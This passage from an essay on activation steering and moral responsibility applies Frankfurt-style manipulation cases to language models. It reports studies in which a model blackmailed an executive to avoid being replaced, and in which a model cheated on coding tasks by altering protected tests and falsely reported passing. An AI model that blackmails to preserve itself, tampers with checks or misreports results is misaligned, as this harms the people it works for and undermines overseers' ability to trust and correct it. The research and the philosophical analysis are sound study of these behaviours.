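Here τ is the floor. If the activation already extends further than τ along v, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it falls short, the formula adds the difference. In the two-number model, a floor of 4 on the wedding number turns the tax question's (3, 1) into (3, 4) and leaves the cake question's (3, 6) unchanged. A state of (3, 2) would also become (3, 4), so capping works like a clamp below the floor.

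*The Assistant Axis* tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. Capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering the models' overall scores on ability tests. The floor was close to the assistant character's typical value, so capping probably makes small changes to many ordinary answers too.

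Both methods resemble an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and could make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thought that Jones is responsible, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Like Black, a cap that never acts during an answer doesn't affect the outcome. It changes no activations, so the model writes what it would have written without the cap, and the cap doesn't excuse the model.

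When the condition is met, however, steering can do a lot of damage even if it is seldom on. Suppose a model praises 73 per cent of good restaurant plans and 12 per cent of bad ones, so a serious flaw lowers the log-odds of praise by 3. If the engineer adds 3 to the log-odds in every conversation, the model praises 98 per cent of good plans and 73 per cent of bad ones, so a serious flaw still makes praise less likely. If she adds 3 only when the model's activations show that it has found a serious flaw, the model praises 73 per cent of both. She steers less often and adds the same amount for bad plans, but the model's praise no longer depends on whether the plan is good.

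### What a brief edit leaves behind

An edit to one token can affect the rest of an answer several hundred tokens long. The words that the model writes under the edit's influence stay in the text, and the model builds on them as it continues. The edit also changes the states that the model stores for that token, which it uses directly when computing later tokens.

For each token, every layer stores lists of numbers called keys and values. The key affects how much attention later tokens pay to this one, and the value is the information they get from it. An attention head, the part of a layer that collects information from earlier tokens, computes a weighted average of the values:

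o = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Suppose two earlier tokens have values of 0 and 8 and weights of 3 and 1. Their weighted average is 2. If an edit to the second token raises its weight to 3, the average becomes 4, even though nobody has edited the token the model is now processing.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added steering vectors to a short span starting with the last token of the prompt, and sometimes to that token alone. Across four models and five tasks, this often had much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less harm to the models' general abilities. It also affected how the models formatted their final answers after a stretch of reasoning.

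They also proved that, under certain conditions, editing one existing token gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt would. The proof covers one layer at a time and holds the other stored states fixed, so it doesn't show that brief steering is equivalent to prompting. Still, it suggests that a one-token edit may be more like adding a word to the prompt than taking over the model's reasoning, though the model can't read the edit as it could read a word.

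*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes an even more limited intervention, in which the engineer edits only the stored keys and values, and only once, after the model has processed the prompt.

In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, only stored states could carry the vector's influence forward, and that influence was strongest where the model's answer was least secure. It hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. It shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 8 percentage points on questions with no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 26 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

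An edit is easier to undo while the model is still computing a token than after it has written one, because subtracting the steering vector doesn't remove text already written. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving any other changes it had caused in place. In all 14 tests, this removed the specific effect of the steering unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around layers 18 to 25. Before then, the other changes were not enough to sustain the effect without the vector.

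Suppose the engineer steers the model only while it writes "This plan is excellent", and the model then defends the plan for 300 words without steering. Someone who blurts out a compliment and spends ten minutes defending it can't blame the whole speech on the impulse. The model has a better excuse if the states it stored while being steered still push it towards praise. The engineer can test this by keeping the four words and having the model recompute its states without the steering vector. If the model now mentions that the plan leaves out rent, the stored states were keeping it from doing so. If it still praises the plan, the four words alone were enough to keep the praise going, and the model could read and withdraw them.

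### A push towards something the agent might have done anyway

Matheson doesn't think the button excuses the Plum of 2014, and suggests it may only be luck that this Plum needed it to reason egoistically enough to kill White. In slightly different circumstances, Plum could have killed him with no neuroscientists involved.

This argument works better for some steered models than for others. A model that falsely praises one bad plan in ten without steering could easily have praised this one unsteered. If it does so only once in a million runs, it could still have praised this one, but only in the sense that almost anybody could do almost anything. The argument is also less secure for Plum than Matheson suggests. Many people are often selfish, and sometimes very selfish, but wouldn't kill a colleague in anything like their present circumstances. To apply the argument to a model, we need to know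 how often it performs the particular act without steering, and its general tendency to flatter or cheat is a poor guide to that.

Mele's Carl, whom somebody manipulates into eating snacks, is easier to hold responsible than Plum, who is manipulated into murder. This is partly because eating a snack deserves hardly any blame, so we should be careful about extending the verdict on Carl to murder. The subliminal messages in De Marco's version of Carl's story add a temptation, but in Matheson's version Carl already wants the snacks, and the manipulation may instead weaken whatever was holding him back.

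Steering can strengthen a temptation or weaken a restraint. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes vectors that researchers made for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories about characters who felt those emotions. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, the unsteered model resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time.

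Adding the vector for "desperate" raised this rate, and adding the one for "calm" lowered it. Reducing the vector for "nervous" also led to more blackmail, which Anthropic compares to removing the model's hesitation. (The released version of the model rarely blackmails anybody.)

Some philosophers think that responsibility comes in degrees, so manipulation can reduce it without removing it. In 2013, Justin Coates and Philip Swenson argued that the more responsive people are to reasons, the more responsible they are for what they do. In 2016, Dana Nelkin argued that people deserve less blame when doing the right thing would have taken more effort or a greater sacrifice. On either view, a stronger temptation or a weaker restraint can reduce blame.

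We don't know whether anything takes effort for a model. These philosophers could instead measure how strong a reason it takes to bring the rate of a harmful act under steering back down to its unsteered rate.

### From 10 per cent to 50 per cent

Suppose a model performs a harmful act in 10 per cent of runs without steering and in 50 per cent with it. We can imagine 100 pairs of runs that are alike except for the vector. If steering never prevents the act, the model performs it in both runs of 10 pairs, and only in the steered run of 40 pairs. The share of steered acts that would not have happened without steering is:

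(50 − 10) ÷ 50 = 0.8

So from the two rates, we can conclude only that the steering made the difference in at least 80 per cent of the steered acts. The share is exactly 80 per cent if steering never prevents the act, and higher if it does so in some pairs. At the extreme, steering prevents all 10 of the original acts and causes all 50 of the steered ones.

The 80 per cent is a proportion of the acts, so it doesn't show that the steering deserves 80 per cent of the blame for each act and the model 20 per cent. An outside influence also doesn't excuse an act just because the act wouldn't have happened without it. If a shop stops locking its door and has five thefts a year instead of one, four of the five wouldn't have happened with the door locked, but the thieves are still fully to blame for all five.

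The model's share of responsibility depends on how it behaves without steering as well as on how strongly it is steered. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made a vector for the state of a task going badly, using stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by altering a test it had been told to leave alone.

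On one of these tasks, the model cheated in 41 per cent of runs without steering. It cheated in 75 per cent when the researchers added a vector one-eighth as long as a typical activation, and in 87 per cent when the vector was one-quarter as long. The table compares these results with the made-up example, again on the assumption that steering never prevents the act.

| Steering | Rate without it | Rate with it | Odds multiplied by | Share of steered acts that needed it |
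|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 10% | 50% | 9 | 80% |
| One-eighth of activation length | 41% | 75% | 4.3 | 45% |
| One-quarter of activation length | 41% | 87% | 9.6 | 53% |

The push in the last row is slightly larger than the one in the made-up example, but a much smaller share of the acts depended on it because this model often cheated without steering. Using that share to measure blame would mean excusing the two models to very different extents for giving in to almost the same push. The change in the odds is more useful for judging how much harder the steering made it to hold back. However, these rates come from one model and one task, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that the same internal state was related differently to cheating in another model, GPT-OSS-20B.

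An engineer can test whether a single act needed the steering by replaying the run without the vector, but the result is less conclusive than it looks, even with the same random numbers. Once one word differs, a random number that picked "excellent" in the first run may pick an unrelated word in the second. Two programs with identical token probabilities could also use different rules to convert the same random numbers into tokens, and so produce different versions of what the unsteered model would have written.

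Replaying the same case many times, with and without steering, is safer. Suppose the model falsely praises one restaurant plan in half of its steered runs but in only 2 of 200 unsteered ones. Then at least 98 per cent of the false praise for this plan in the steered runs would not have occurred without the steering, even if the average over all bad plans is only 80 per cent.

The engineer can also replay a run from partway through. If the model cheated by altering a test, she could keep everything it wrote before that point and let it continue without the steering vector. If it still altered the test in most replays, what it had already written was enough to lead it to do so without steering. The steering could have made a difference only earlier, perhaps when the model gave up on an honest solution.

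### Does more steering mean less responsibility?

Whether a model's responsibility falls steadily as steering gets stronger might depend on whether the steering makes it harder or easier to hold back. On another of the impossible tasks, the unsteered model cheated in 97 per cent of runs. Subtracting the vector reduced this to 83 per cent at one-eighth of a typical activation's length, 39 per cent at one-quarter and zero at one-half. In the 39 per cent of runs where it still cheated at one-quarter, the model did so even though the steering was pushing it away from cheating. It has less excuse than it would have had without the steering, just as a man has less excuse for starting a fight after taking a sedative.

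Stronger steering can also affect different abilities than weaker steering does. At steering strengths up to one-quarter of activation length, in either direction, the model still recognised that it couldn't satisfy the tests, but the steering changed how long it tried honest solutions before it cheated. If a model steered this way has an excuse, it must concern the model's control over its actions, since the model seems to have understood its situation.

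At a steering strength of one-half, the model stopped cheating because it could hardly recognize failure any more. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after receiving a message that it had failed. These reports were false, but it would be unfair to call them lies, because the model's excuse would now be ignorance.

Steering may also change which act the model commits. Anthropic found that a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Anyone who counted only cases of blackmail might think the model had recovered its self-control. If the model would otherwise have committed blackmail in some of the runs where it exposed the affair, the assumption that steering never prevents the act is also false.

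A calm tone is not evidence that the steering was weak. When Anthropic added the "desperate" vector during impossible programming tasks, the model cheated more, though its written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical.

In unsteered runs, Qwen's activations moved along the "going badly" direction by about 2 per cent of their length in the ten turns before it cheated. They reached the same level at some point in 73 per cent of the runs in which it never cheated. So a shift of this size does not seem to make cheating unavoidable, and a steering vector of the same size would be a weak excuse. But even the one-eighth push was about five times as large.

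The frequency of steering raises a different problem. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same flattery vector at the same strength, one in every conversation and the other in one conversation out of a thousand. The copy steered less often should have less of an excuse, but its flattery seems more foreign to it, because its false praise is an exception among hundreds of honest reviews, while the other copy flatters people in every conversation.

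Some of the philosophers' conditions support this reaction. The Plum of 2001 meets Hume's condition about character only because the neuroscientists made him egoistic so often. If they had done it just once, the murder would have been out of character. So under Hume's condition, the murder counts as more his own if they manipulate him more often. On Matheson's views, too, a lasting change can leave more responsibility than a passing one. In a 2014 paper, he argued that someone whose manipulators give him a whole new moral personality is responsible for what he does with it, yet Matheson can't accept that the Plum of 2001 is responsible.

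But the Plum of 2001 is also under total control while the neuroscientists are at work, and that may be the real reason for excusing him. The two copies of the flattering model are a fairer comparison because their steering differs only in how often it happens. In the conversation we are judging, both copies have the same activations and are equally likely to write any given reply, and their other conversations don't affect the result. If one copy is less responsible than the other, it must be because of what they do in those other conversations.

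A better measure of how foreign an act is to a model is how often the model does the same thing with the steering off. Both copies falsely praise one bad plan in ten without the vector, so by this measure the praise is equally foreign to both. Rare steering probably seems worse because we imagine that it makes the model do something it would never do otherwise. It is still a better excuse in one respect, because a model that runs unsteered 999 times out of a thousand has an obvious standard of normal behaviour, whereas it is debatable which version of a constantly steered model should be the standard.

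### Sharing responsibility with the engineer

Steering can make the model less responsible without making the engineer more responsible by the same amount. If two men push a stranger's car off a cliff together, each can be fully to blame.

Even causal contributions don't always add up to 100 per cent. In one of Riedler and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3 per cent of unclear questions with steering alone, 44 per cent with a prompt alone and 92 per cent with both. Removing the steering from the combination lowers the rate by 48 percentage points, and removing the prompt lowers it by 89. These drops add up to 137 points, more than the original 92, so they can't be shares of it. If a user asks a model for flattery while an engineer steers it towards flattery, there may be no correct way to divide the result, let alone the blame, between them.

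The engineer's responsibility depends on what she knew and intended, and the model's depends on what it could still understand and do while steered. If she steers it lightly to deceive restaurant owners, both may be to blame. If she steers it so strongly that the missing rent hardly affects its answer, most or all of the blame is hers. But if the steering was strong and the false praise was a side effect nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame.

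Responsibility is easier to share when one party is helping the other. Following John Bishop, Buckareff holds that a helper who serves the agent's own aims doesn't replace the agent. On his view, Plum would share responsibility with neuroscientists who had pledged to help him.

This is hard to reconcile with Bishop's view that Peacocke's neurophysiologist still decides how the patient's arm will move, even with a policy of matching the patient's intentions. The neuroscientists' pledge looks much like that policy, and if they could break it whenever they liked, Plum's decision would seem to be just as much up to them.

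A steered model may keep some responsibility if it consented to the steering. Buckareff says that another agent's involvement undermines the first agent's agency particularly when the first agent isn't knowingly cooperating. If a murderer asks a friend to steady his arm, the shot is still his, even though the friend could have let go. A model could cooperate in a similar way if, with the steering off, an engineer explained what a vector would do and the model agreed to use it for a task it had already chosen.

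Even without such an agreement, a vector may further an aim the model already has. Suppose an unsteered model has set out to convince a woman that her bad restaurant plan is sound, and an engineer who knows this adds a vector that makes its writing more persuasive. The engineer is an accomplice, and the model can't use the vector as an excuse for trying to deceive her. It may have some excuse for the extra money she loses because the vector made the writing more persuasive.
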